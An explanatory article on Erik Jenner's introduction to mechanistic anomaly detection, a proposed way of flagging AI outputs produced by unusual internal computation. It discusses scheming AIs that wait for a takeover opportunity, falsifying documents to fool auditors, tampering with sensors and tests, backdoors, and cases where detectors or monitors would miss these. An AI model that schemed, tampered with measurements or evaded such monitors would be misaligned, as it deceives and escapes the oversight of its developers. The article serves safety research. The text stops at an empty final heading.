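# Erik Jenner's "A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection"

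## What the post proposes: detecting unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed safety technique for AI systems. A detector monitors the computation behind each of an AI's outputs and flags those whose computation is unlike that behind outputs people already have reason to trust. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems acting as people intend. Erik Jenner, who was not affiliated with ARC, explained it in a post on the forum LessWrong on 4 April 2024, titled *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*. The post is the first of two in the series *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*. The second, by Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels, proposes research projects.

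Ordinary anomaly detection is older and simpler than MAD. Mark Xu, who worked on MAD at ARC, described it in an interview with Filan (2023) with the example of a widget factory. The owner cannot define a bad widget but knows that the average widget is good, so she measures every widget and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Xu compares the widgets to an AI's reasoning. During training, developers can check the AI's results and satisfy themselves that the reasoning behind them is good on average. Later, the AI may do something harmful that no available measurement would reveal, so a detector has to examine the reasoning itself.

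"Reasoning" here means the computation inside a neural network, which turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone who runs the network can record them, but interpreting them is much harder. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to do this by working out which algorithm a network has learned and what its parts represent. Jenner suggests that a detector may need only a fraction of that understanding.

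Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, had set out MAD in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Much of his post concerns what would count as an explanation of a model's behaviour. His main candidate is the heuristic argument, a formal explanation that is weaker than a proof and can be revised in light of new facts. Jenner keeps the idea of MAD but gives heuristic arguments a minor role. He wrote for people who want to run experiments on existing networks and for readers who know interpretability, so he starts from interpretability methods. This makes the idea easier to try out, but it leaves out the formal theory of explanation, which ARC hopes would yield a method that keeps working however capable models become. Jenner doesn't define a "reason", and he and his colleagues acknowledge in the companion post that finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

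### SmartVault and the tampered camera

Christiano and Jenner both use a thought experiment that Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond. It has sensors, and an AI operates actuators that can stop a robber. Jenner simplifies this to one camera pointed at the diamond and one model. The model takes a plan (a sequence of actions) and predicts the image that the camera will record afterwards. The system can choose a plan by best-of-k sampling, which means generating k candidates, running each through the model, and carrying out the one whose predicted image looks best.

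The owner cares about the diamond, while the procedure scores plans only by the picture. The picture normally shows whether the diamond is safe, but a robber could put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in place, then take the real one. Best-of-k sampling would rate that future as highly as one in which nobody touched the diamond. It could even favour plans that help the robber hide the theft, since those plans also lead to a good picture.

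This is measurement tampering, in which the measurements look good but the thing they are meant to measure is not good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives a more everyday case. Developers train a coding model by rewarding it when its program passes a set of tests, and the model sometimes forces the tests to pass without completing the task. The same researchers, at the safety organisation Redwood Research, also wrote a version of SmartVault as a large collection of short Python programs. The vault is a list, the diamond is an object in it, and three measurements check the highest shine in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one of their examples, the robber's code removes the diamond and leaves a rock of equal hardness. Earlier lines have overwritten the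 other two checks, so all three measurements give the same results as if the diamond were still there.

Jenner is hopeful because the predicting model probably contains information about the tampering. If the robber sets up the screen badly, so that some of the real background shows around it, and the model still predicts this flawed image correctly, then it very likely represents the screen somewhere in its activations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is Christiano, Cotra and Xu's name for the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where people cannot check. MAD requires less than this, because a detector only has to detect that something other than the usual cause produced the picture, without establishing that there is a screen.

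### The toy network

Jenner illustrates this with an imaginary network simple enough to draw. From the action plan, the network first computes its best guess about which of three states the world will be in: the diamond is safe, the diamond is stolen and a screen hides the theft, or the diamond is stolen and there is no screen. It then turns that state into a camera image. The first two states produce the same image, a diamond in its place, so anyone who sees only that image can't tell whether the diamond is safe, although the network computed this in the first step.

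At the start, the researchers know none of this and see the model as one large network. Understanding it on every possible input, including tampering, may be very hard for people who do not know how a camera can be fooled. So they study only inputs that they are sure involve no tampering, for instance because they wrote the action plans themselves and know what each action does. Only two of the three states occur on these inputs. The researchers identify the parts of the network that stand for a safe diamond and an open theft, and work out how each leads to an image. They can see that the network has another part, but it never made a difference on the inputs they studied, and they leave it unexplained.

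They now have a partial explanation, so they can check whether the value of each part they understand follows from the values of the parts that feed into it.

| Where the plan leads | Active state in the network | Predicted image | Does the partial explanation account for the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | "Safe" | Diamond in place | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, no screen | "Stolen openly" | No diamond | Yes |
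| Diamond stolen behind a screen | The part nobody studied | Diamond in place | No |

In the last case, the image shows a diamond although the part that represents a safe diamond is inactive. The explanation does not account for such an image, so some other part of the network must have caused it. The researchers can flag the input without knowing what that part does or ever having seen an example of tampering.

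The step from interpretability to MAD comes from noticing that the check doesn't depend on what the network's parts mean. If we call the parts A and B and the output C, the mismatch is still visible. On the trusted inputs, C showed a diamond exactly when A was active, but on the new input C shows a diamond while A is inactive. We need to know which parts of the network belong to the explanation and how they depend on each other, but we don't need human-readable names for them. A program could therefore search for such an explanation automatically, without anyone having to interpret it. Other kinds of explanation also become candidates, since they no longer have to be interpretable to people. Human judgement is still needed to choose the trusted inputs, because somebody must be right that they contain no tampering.

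The toy network is also probably an easier case than a real one, because a separate part of it handles tampering. ARC discusses a model that behaves well in training and acts against its developers after deployment, and Christiano expects both behaviours to involve the same parts of the model. A detector that only listed which parts were active would then miss the change. The explanation would have to cover how the parts combine, which is a much more demanding requirement.

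### The task, stated exactly

Jenner's general version of the problem has three components: a function f, in practice a neural network; a distribution of trusted inputs, on which f is assumed to behave normally; and a distribution of untrusted inputs, each of which may be normal or anomalous. The detector must classify each untrusted input as one or the other. Whoever builds the detector has f and a sample of trusted inputs, and may also have an unlabeled sample of untrusted inputs. Whether an input is anomalous depends on f as well as on the input. For example, two networks could receive the same plan and return the same picture, but one could compute it in its usual way and the other in a new way.

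The problem is hard because the untrusted inputs have no labels. If somebody could mark a few thousand of them as normal or anomalous, an engineer could train a classifier on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. Roger and colleagues do this with the hidden answers to their own benchmark to learn how well a detector could do at best. Outside a benchmark, nobody can label the untrusted inputs, because they are the ones people do not understand. Roger and colleagues sketch how a developer might end up in this position. A company first trains an AI to imitate human demonstrations, and at that stage people understand its actions well enough to rule out tampering. It then trains the AI further by rewarding good measurements, and from some point on nobody can tell whether a good measurement is the result of tampering.

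The Python vaults are an example of such data. Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates for actions, none of which can produce a false report of a diamond, and 76 hard ones. They built the trusted programs from easy templates only and the untrusted programs from both kinds. The training set holds 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs. In half of the untrusted programs, all three measurements report a diamond, and in one in five of those the diamond is gone. The detector has to find these cases without training on any confirmed examples. The untrusted programs also contain unfamiliar actions whether or not anyone has tampered, so a detector that reacts to unfamiliarity alone will flag programs without tampering too.

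ARC defines the task much as Jenner does, but asks how much of an output is due to new reasons, not just whether it is. In ARC's version, f returns a number, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and E[f] is its average over the training set. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the training set, and how much from new ones. A detector would still need a threshold to turn that amount into a flag. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) still use this basic framing in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They start from a trusted set and ask to what extent samples from it can explain the model's output on a new input.

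### Two relaxations of the safety goal

Jenner starts with an ambitious aim, building useful AI systems that never do anything too bad, and relaxes it twice. First, MAD only has to flag outputs as the AI produces them, rather than remove all bad behaviour from the AI beforehand. This could still be enough if the developer can tolerate discarding the flagged outputs, or can use the flags as a training signal so that the AI produces fewer of them. Xu, in conversation with Filan, described a similar routine in which the developer takes the system offline and retrains it on the case that set off the alarm. But ARC points out that a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe where the stakes are high, and that people may be unable to judge a flagged case even after seeing it.

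The second relaxation is that the detector flags outputs that arose for unusual reasons, without trying to recognise bad ones. Many unusual reasons are harmless. In ARC's example, a language model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true, either because it represents the first as true or because it represents the second as true. If only the first case occurred in the trusted data, the second would be a mechanistic anomaly. Jenner accepts such false alarms as long as they are not excessive. But he needs every bad output to have an unusual reason, and he presents this as a hope that depends on finding the right notion of "reason".

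Unusual reasons are also different from unusual inputs or outputs. In his interview with Filan, Xu gives the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives two numbers larger than any in its training data. A detector that examined inputs would flag them, but a mechanistic detector should not if the model adds them by its usual method. For outputs, Filan brought up an AI journalist covering an event unlike anything in its training, the short-lived mutiny in Russia in June 2023. Its article would be unlike any it had written before, but Xu would not want it flagged if the AI was still describing what its cameras show. He would want it flagged if the AI had started making the story up.

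The text in the made-up story might read exactly like honest reporting, so Jenner does not rely on outputs. Once they are complex enough, people may be unable to tell good ones from bad, and the same may be true of inputs. He therefore reads the name as "[mechanistic anomaly] detection", meaning that the anomaly is in the mechanism and any kind of tool may be used to find it. A statistical test that treats activations as meaningless numbers would qualify if it picked out the right cases, but using a sophisticated interpretability tool only to detect strange inputs would address a different problem.

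## Whether bad behaviour always has an unusual reason

Jenner hopes that bad outputs have unusual reasons, and he illustrates this with a story about a small company run entirely by AIs. The owner wants the AIs to make money but not to do anything illegal or underhand, such as setting up extra AI data centres without her approval. A human auditor, assisted by AI, inspects the company regularly. The worry is that the company's AIs will fool the auditor, as some human-run firms try to fool the tax authorities.

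The owner therefore adds an extra output to the AI's network and trains that output to predict the auditor's verdict. She also collects a small set of trusted cases, which she monitors so closely that she is sure nobody tried to fool the auditor. Later, whenever the network predicts a good audit, a detector checks whether it does so for the same reasons as in the trusted cases. If not, the owner orders a deeper audit than she could afford to run every time.

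In the trusted cases, the network predicts that the auditor will be satisfied because the company has done nothing too bad. If the AIs have falsified documents, the network may make the same prediction, but partly because it predicts that the auditor will miss the falsification. That reason was never important in the trusted cases, so there is a difference for the detector to find even though the predicted verdict is the same. This argument assumes that the network takes the falsification into account. If it predicted the verdict only from how the documents look, a good enough forgery would leave its computation unchanged.

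Jenner also considers a harder version, in which even a detailed audit can't establish what the company did. The owner then has to draw her trusted cases from simpler activities, and the detector has to work on more complicated ones. Nobody can check the flagged cases either, so Jenner suggests treating them all as bad.

A detector of this kind depends on four premises:

1. There is a definition of the reason for an output that a program can apply to a neural network.
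2. The trusted data contain almost no outputs that look good for bad reasons.
3. Bad outputs have reasons that are absent from the trusted data.
4. Good outputs mostly do not have such new reasons.

If good outputs often had new reasons too, the detector could still catch the bad ones, but it would also flag much of the AI's useful work.

### How clean the trusted data must be

In the appendix to ARC's 2022 post, Christiano tries to turn the idea of a reason into a rule for flagging. He starts with a simplified case in which the diamond in SmartVault can appear safe for N separate reasons. Reason k accounts for a share p_k of the training cases in which the diamond appears safe, so the shares add up to 1. The owner does not know which reasons are bad, but she has prepared the training data carefully enough to believe that the bad ones together account for at most a small share, ε.

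Christiano calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if its shares add up to at least 1 − ε. When the diamond appears safe on a new input, the detector checks every plausibly good set and flags the input if any of them fails to explain it.

The rule works because the set of all truly good reasons must be one of the plausibly good sets. Leaving out the bad reasons loses at most ε, so the truly good set still reaches 1 − ε. That set does not explain a case of tampering, so the detector flags the case even though nobody has specified which reasons are good.

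The table applies the rule to invented numbers, with ε = 0.001. Set A comes from a vault that thieves often attack, and set B from one they rarely attack.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share in set A | Flagged under A? | Share in set B | Flagged under B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.9 | No | 0.9991 | No |
| A defence stops the theft | 0.0995 | No | 0.0004 | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.0005 | Yes | 0.0005 | Yes |

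Under A, a plausibly good set must include both "no theft" and "theft stopped", which together reach 0.9995. It doesn't need to include tampering, so the detector flags only tampering. Under B, "no theft" alone reaches 0.9991. A set containing only that reason is therefore plausibly good, but it doesn't explain a successful defence, so the detector flags both tampering and successful defences.

No other choice of ε would work for set B. To catch tampering, ε must be at least 0.0005, but then a plausibly good set can also leave out the defence, whose share is 0.0004. The owner would have to remove some of the tampering from her data or add more examples of successful defences.

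The rule can go wrong even on entirely familiar inputs. In ARC's example, a billion equally important factors make the diamond look stable, and ε is one in a billion. Each factor is then rare enough to leave out, so the detector can't distinguish any of them from tampering. ARC considers this manageable because the developer can make ε smaller, which requires cleaner data, or have the AI produce plans whose reasons occur about as often as they did in training.

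### What counts as a reason

Christiano's rule assumes a list of reasons, which a real network does not come with. He hoped to apply the rule to parts of a heuristic argument, but some ways of dividing an explanation into parts would not work. Choosing a part has to resemble picking terms from a sum. If parts could be chosen to include or exclude any individual case, then for every new input there would be a part that covered all of the training data and left out only that input, so the detector would flag every new input.

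It is also uncertain whether a program can always distinguish two reasons that people can see are different. In a comment under ARC's post, Christiano gives an example from number theory. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass this test, and the smallest is 561. A number can therefore pass for two quite different reasons, but a small change to the test separates them. Christiano knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient method could tell apart. He had no general argument that an efficient method must always exist, and asked for counterexamples.

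David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, explained in May 2025 that researchers there often set the definition aside by assuming they had a second model that was slow but trustworthy. In this setup, developers train a faster model to do the same tasks, and an anomaly is a case in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. The detector has to flag these cases without running the slow model, because there isn't time to run it.

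Matolcsi doubts that the assumption helps much. Suppose the fast model is a strong chess program and the slow one searches every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how to match the fast program's activations with steps in the exhaustive search. Without such a match, a detector has no obvious way to use the slow model to tell when the fast one is playing badly on purpose.

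In 2022 about a third of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) research concerned how to solve MAD once a suitable kind of explanation was available. ARC has since changed direction. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind MAD into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it".

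Winer writes for himself, not for ARC as a whole. He couldn't say how MAD would work, and he had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either. He lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and says it is mostly "on the back burner", although many of his colleagues still think it possible. This leaves the first premise unproven and also weakens the arguments about the other premises, because both sides have to rely on an informal sense of what a reason is.

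### An AI with one unchanging motive

A scheming AI, which behaves well in training only because doing so serves its own goals, seems to be a counterexample to the premise that bad outputs have new reasons. When it acts against its developers, it does so for the same reason it behaved well on every trusted input.

Jenner raises this objection himself and replies that "the AI is pursuing its goals" is too shallow an explanation. A sufficient explanation must also cover why the AI thinks this particular output is good for its goals, and he hopes that this would have to include the AI's belief about whether it can now succeed. During training the AI never believed it could succeed, but during an attempted takeover it does, and a detector could pick up the change. He suggests that, similarly, when AIs monitor other AIs, the monitors' reasons for not raising an alarm would change during a real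 coup.

Filan put the problem to Xu using the example of an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and plans to take over on day 50. Xu supposed that training covers only the first 40 days. Any explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training must then include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds and the detector can flag the case.

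Christiano's rule would lead to the same result, as he explained to a commenter, Vikrant Varma. Suppose that the AI decides on each input whether to tell the truth or to turn on its developers, and that in training it always decides to tell the truth. An explanation that replaces this decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth" still accounts for all of the AI's behaviour in training, so it is plausibly a good explanation. It fails on the first input where the AI decides to lie.

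This is a good reply if the explanation covers the decision and the decision never varied in the trusted data. Matolcsi questions both conditions. He expects many false alarms if we define the usual reasons narrowly. If we define them broadly, an AI that always does whatever will gain it power is acting for its usual reason when it attacks. He never understood why ARC believed that some definition in between must work.

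Jenner also points out that a scheming AI may already have done small, unnoticed harm during training, in which case its later attack is not entirely new. Under Christiano's rule, the detector could miss the attack if behaviour that occurred for the same reason made up more than ε of the trusted data. Jenner accepts that the trusted data would come from an AI already scheming, and he would rely on MAD alone only if he were highly confident in it.

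### A model that predicts what people would believe

A commenter on Jenner's post raised a different problem. The model may have learned to predict what a person would believe after looking at the camera footage, rather than whether the diamond is there, especially if that was easier. A search for the parts of the network behind its output would find the parts that predict human belief. The model would use these parts both when the diamond is safe and when a screen fools the observer, so the detector would find the same reason in both cases.

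Jenner agreed that he had glossed over this and distinguished two situations. In the first, called in-distribution detection, the trusted data cover the same range of cases that the AI will later meet. This is possible if people can verify, with enough effort, that a case involves no tampering. They could then collect such a wide range of trusted cases that it would be acceptable to flag everything outside it. Jenner thinks this would already help against rare but disastrous failures, such as an attack by a scheming AI.

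Xu roughly estimates the false alarm rate. If a million trusted samples contain no bad behaviour, then bad behaviour is unlikely to occur at a rate much above one in a million. A detector that flags every mechanism it has never seen should also raise false alarms at a rate of about one in a million, and more samples would lower that rate. But this assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution. Xu gives the example of a model that saw only dates before 2024 in training. The first date in 2024 changes something that had always been constant, so the detector flags it.

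In off-distribution detection, people can verify only easy cases, and the detector has to generalise from them to harder ones. Jenner concedes that this generalisation needs something more. Interpretability could provide it if researchers could recognise the parts of the network that model a human observer. Other methods he mentions rely on assumptions about which solutions training tends to find, including Christiano's idea of comparing several sensors. Jenner is far from confident that these methods will work, but he considers it just as speculative that interpretability will solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

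In a comment on ARC's post, Ramana Kumar made a more general form of the objection. A model may have a concept that matches "the same diamond is still there" on all the training data but differs from ours elsewhere. On a new input, the model could apply its concept as usual even though the real diamond was gone. Christiano replied that his rule allows for this, because it requires only that some explanation cover the training data and not the new input, even if another covers both. He asked what exactly would be happening in the vault and in the network in Kumar's scenario. He couldn't construct an example himself, and tentatively thought none existed.

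Christiano's reply helps only if the computation differs somewhere between the two cases. A model that predicts human belief might first infer that there is a screen and then that it would fool a person. An explanation that went back far enough would then include the screen and could separate the cases. If the model never represents the screen, examining its reasons will not reveal the screen.

### Good outcomes with new causes

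An explanation that goes further back also brings in more harmless differences. ARC acknowledges that a detector may work too well and treat a novel, creative defence as suspiciously as tampering, as it does under set B above. The commenter Vaniver considered this the typical important case, because people often want an AI to do something new. If no drug has ever cured a particular cancer, nobody could check that a new drug cures it for the normal reason.

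Christiano answered that the patient can be healthy for an unusual reason, but should appear healthy on camera for the normal one. Xu likewise wants the AI to be free to keep the diamond in the vault by any means, provided that the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. The detector therefore has to ignore how the diamond came to be safe and check only how its safety leads to the picture.

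Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate usual reasons from new ones in this way. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. The trusted data contain no nanobots, and he finds it hard to believe that any definition would count this as the usual reason for a safe diamond and still count tampering as a new one. His colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases like this, but he suspected that a robber with a slightly unusual drill could cause one. He added that even stating their disagreement was hard, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

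Christiano thought that the problem could not be solved with a single sensor. His proposal uses two, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody attempts a theft, or if a defence stops one, the diamond is safe, which causes both sensors to give good readings. To show why this shared cause matters, Xu supposes that the diamond is present half the time in training. Each sensor reports it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report it only a quarter of the time, but in fact both report it half the time. Any good explanation of the training data has to account for this agreement, and a real diamond being present does so.

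The new rule applies the ε test to the behaviour "both sensors report a diamond". It also requires an explanation to account separately for the camera's reading and the plate's reading on the new input. Among the explanations that qualify, the detector picks the one that least accounts for the two readings occurring together.

When a defence stops a thief, an explanation of the camera's reading has to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. The training data already require the explanation to include the fact that a safe diamond makes both sensors report a diamond. These two facts explain why the sensors agree, so the detector does not flag the defence, however rare defences were in training. When a thief tampers with both sensors, the explanation can attribute each reading to the tampering but leave out the link between the tampering and the sensors' agreement, because tampering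 was too rare in training for that link to matter. The agreement is then unexplained, so the detector flags it.

So an explanation can cover each of two readings without covering both together, which Xu admitted to Filan sounds absurd. This is possible only if the formal notion of explanation does not automatically include every obvious logical consequence. Christiano thought this was plausible for the simple explanations he was working with, but he mostly set the proposal aside until he knew more about how explanations would work. He also noted that the problem is less serious when the aim is to catch a scheming AI, because people may be able to flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise the AI closely in those situations.

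ARC later proposed detecting tampering from the inconsistent sensor readings it produces when half-finished. Suppose a model predicts what two cameras will show after a series of actions, and we can delete some of those actions. If the AI was defending the diamond, deleting half of its actions might let the thief succeed, but both cameras would then show an empty vault. If it was tampering, deleting only the actions that affect one camera would leave only the other showing a diamond. An inconsistent prediction for any subset of the actions would therefore be a sign of tampering.

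Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever, but he knew of no concrete plan for carrying it out and saw little connection to ARC's work on explanations. Checking every subset of actions quickly becomes impractical, since 30 actions have more than a billion subsets, although he expects an efficient search could avoid checking them all. He is more concerned about an AI that pays people to tamper with the cameras. If we delete the payment, nobody tampers, so the cameras still agree. ARC might respond by deleting parts of the explanation instead of actions, but an explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea what the model would predict without them.

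The proposal can also flag an honest AI. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and tamper with every camera, and the AI successfully defends them all. If we delete half its actions, the robber gains control of some cameras but not others, and the predicted images disagree. The detector would then flag the AI for tampering it had prevented. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

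## How the proposed detectors work

Experimenters can build a detector without defining what a reason is if they choose something a program can compute in its place. Jenner's post surveys four candidates: the part of the network that produces an output, the pattern of the network's activations, the behaviour that survives further training, and ARC's heuristic arguments. Each is meant to give a score for a new input, and a high score suggests that the network produced its output in an unusual way.

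### Circuit search and causal scrubbing

In interpretability research, a circuit is the set of parts and connections in a network that produce a behaviour. Jenner suggests searching automatically for a circuit that accounts for the network's outputs on trusted data, then testing whether the same circuit accounts for the network's output on a new input. The test comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

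Causal scrubbing tests a claim about how a network works by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the claim is true. Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The claim is that part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. Similarly, we can take B's activation from a run on (1, 9, 2) and C's from a run on any input. If the claim is right, the network still gives the correct answer. The full algorithm works back from the output, making such swaps at every step, and repeats this for many random choices of inputs. It then compares the average loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, with the original network's.

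Researchers often test whether a part matters by setting its activation to zero, but the part may never output zero normally. If a part always outputs roughly 5 and later parts depend on this, zeroing it breaks the network even though the part carries no information about the input. Replacing its activation with one from another input keeps the value at roughly 5 and removes only the connection to the current input.

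In the simplest version for anomaly detection, the detector looks for a circuit that keeps the loss on trusted data low when everything outside it is scrubbed, meaning replaced with activations from random trusted inputs. It flags a new input if the scrubbed network's loss is much higher on that input. If nobody knows the right answer for the new input, the detector could instead measure how far the scrubbed output is from the network's normal output. In the toy network, the circuit can omit the part that handles tampering. When a screen hides a theft, scrubbing replaces that part's activation with an inactive one from a trusted input. The scrubbed network then no longer predicts a diamond, so the detector flags the input.

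The same method could catch a scheming AI if the AI checks for a chance to take over using a separate activation that the circuit omits. But if the circuit includes the check, the scrubbed network behaves as badly as the real one, and the detector finds nothing unusual.

The result therefore depends on which circuit the search returns, and Jenner concedes that the search is difficult. The circuit has to be small. The whole network would pass the test on trusted data, but scrubbing would then change nothing and the detector would never flag anything. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns similar requirements into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains anything superfluous. A network with only 100 parts has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and testing even one can be slow because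 causal scrubbing follows every path through the explanation separately. In the worst case, the number of paths grows exponentially with the explanation's size.

A discussion under Redwood Research's post describes a shortcut in which the program resamples each part separately, keeps the parts whose resampling does the most damage, and repeats this with the parts that feed into them. The shortcut can miss parts that substitute for each other, since resampling only one of them changes little.

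Even careful work by hand leaves much unexplained. Redwood Research studied how a two-layer language model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Their initial explanation recovered 35% of the model's performance, where 100% is the original performance and 0% is performance with randomly shuffled answers. Several corrections raised this to 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that he did not really know what such numbers meant. He now recommends judging work on model internals by practical tasks, such as detecting measurement tampering. An imperfect explanation could still be good enough to detect tampering, as long as anomalies raise the scrubbed loss well above its usual level on normal inputs.

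An incomplete circuit can also pass the test. Some networks contain a rule of thumb along with other parts that suppress it where it doesn't apply. If the rule applies to every trusted input, the suppressing parts never help, so the search leaves them out. The detector may then flag a harmless input on which the network correctly suppresses the rule.

Causal scrubbing is closely related to causal abstraction, which summarises a network's computation as a simpler system of causes and effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory. In their companion post *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels consider such abstractions less general than heuristic arguments but already usable at scale.

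### Outlier detection on activations

A much simpler approach is to record the network's activations on trusted inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and flag new activations that are too unlikely. It assumes that an unusual reason leads to unusual activations. Jenner's main example uses a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance:

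d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of activations on the new input, and μ is their average on trusted data. The matrix Σ describes how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. For a single unit, d is the number of standard deviations between its activation and the average.

For two units with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the formula becomes d = √[(a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19], where a and b are the two activations. The point (1.5, 1.5) scores about 1.5, and (1.5, −1.5) scores about 6.7. The rule in the widget factory that Xu described to Filan would pass both points, because it checks each measurement separately and both 1.5 and −1.5 are ordinary values for either unit. The second point scores higher because the two units nearly always rise and fall together. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, and at the second point it is 3.

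Real layers have thousands of units. For a layer with 4,000 units, Σ contains about 8 million correlations, and it has no inverse if there are fewer trusted examples than units. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) study models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and by a faulty rule when it contains Bob. They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the correct answer from each layer's activations, and fit the Gaussian only to the probes' outputs, which are far fewer than the activations. For one of their scores in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) keep only the directions in which the trusted activations vary. This makes the calculation possible, but it discards any change in the other directions, which could be the clearest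 sign of a new mechanism.

A Gaussian also has only one centre. If a unit is always near −3 or near 3 on trusted inputs, its average is 0, so a new value of 0 gets the best possible score even though no trusted input produced it. More flexible density models avoid this. A normalizing flow, for example, learns a reversible transformation that turns the activations into a simple distribution whose probabilities are easy to calculate. Johnston and colleagues try one, along with the local outlier factor, which checks whether a new point has fewer close neighbours than the points around it.

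These scores work online, meaning the detector judges each input as it arrives, using only trusted data. An offline detector can also use the unlabelled test inputs as a group. Johnston and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test data, then compare how likely a given input is under each. Offline detection may help a developer catch more anomalies over time, but it's less suited to cases where the first anomaly could be a disaster.

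Jenner also mentions autoencoders, networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on trusted activations should reconstruct similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly. In the example with two units, the best linear autoencoder that compresses them to one number stores their average and uses it as the reconstruction of both.

| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder's reconstruction | Reconstruction error |
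|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 6.7 | (0, 0) | 2.1 |
| (10, 10) | 10.3 | (10, 10) | 0 |

The last row shows an anomaly that this autoencoder misses. Both activations are ten standard deviations above average, but they still vary together as usual, so the autoencoder reconstructs them perfectly.

Jenner calls such methods arguably unprincipled when they treat activations as meaningless lists of numbers and ignore how the network computes one from another. An activation can be unusual without affecting the output, and many activations reflect the input. In the original Alice and Bob data, every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by flagging prompts without that name. When Johnston and colleagues used many names and tested the detectors on new names, detection became much harder on many tasks.

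They also tried basing the detector more closely on the model's mechanism. They used a quick approximation called attribution patching to estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if they replaced each part's activation with, for example, its average. They then looked for outliers among these effects. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no such method consistently beat detectors that use only activations. This fits Jenner's expectation that the simple methods would be strong baselines. Those methods take little compute, and any representation the network has of a screen or a faulty rule would be in its activations. They could still fail on a model whose activations hide the difference, a weakness that Keenan and colleagues emphasise.

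### Fine-tuning on trusted data

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a certain trigger. A classic defence is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on clean examples in the hope that it stops responding to the trigger. Jenner notes that this doesn't always work. To use fine-tuning for detection, a developer could run the original model and the fine-tuned copy on the same input and flag the input if their outputs differ.

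Roger and colleagues apply a similar idea to measurement tampering. They fine-tune a model on trusted data to predict whether all measurements will be positive, by minimising the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if all measurements are positive and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives to y = 1. If all measurements are positive on a new input but p is low, the detector suspects tampering.

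On the trusted data, the measurements are all positive exactly when the diamond is there. The model could therefore learn to predict either the diamond or the measurements, and only predicting the diamond would reveal tampering. Roger and colleagues expect this to work if the diamond is easier to predict than the measurements and the untrusted inputs are not too different from the trusted ones. The method never examines how the model makes its predictions, so it depends entirely on which of the two the model learns to predict.

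Their exclusion fine-tuning is meant to influence that choice. The researchers train the model on all the data to predict each measurement separately. They also train it to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but for this prediction they leave out untrusted examples in which any measurement is negative. They hope the model will then base the combined prediction on the diamond, without learning to combine separate signs of tampering with each sensor.

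Fine-tuning can't expose a scheming AI in the same way. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* points out that the trusted data in that case are the normal training data. The AI already behaves well on them, so more training is unlikely to change it much. The fine-tuned copy would probably act against its developers in the same situations as the original, leaving no disagreement to detect. A backdoored model differs because its bad behaviour came from training examples that the clean data leave out.

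### Heuristic arguments

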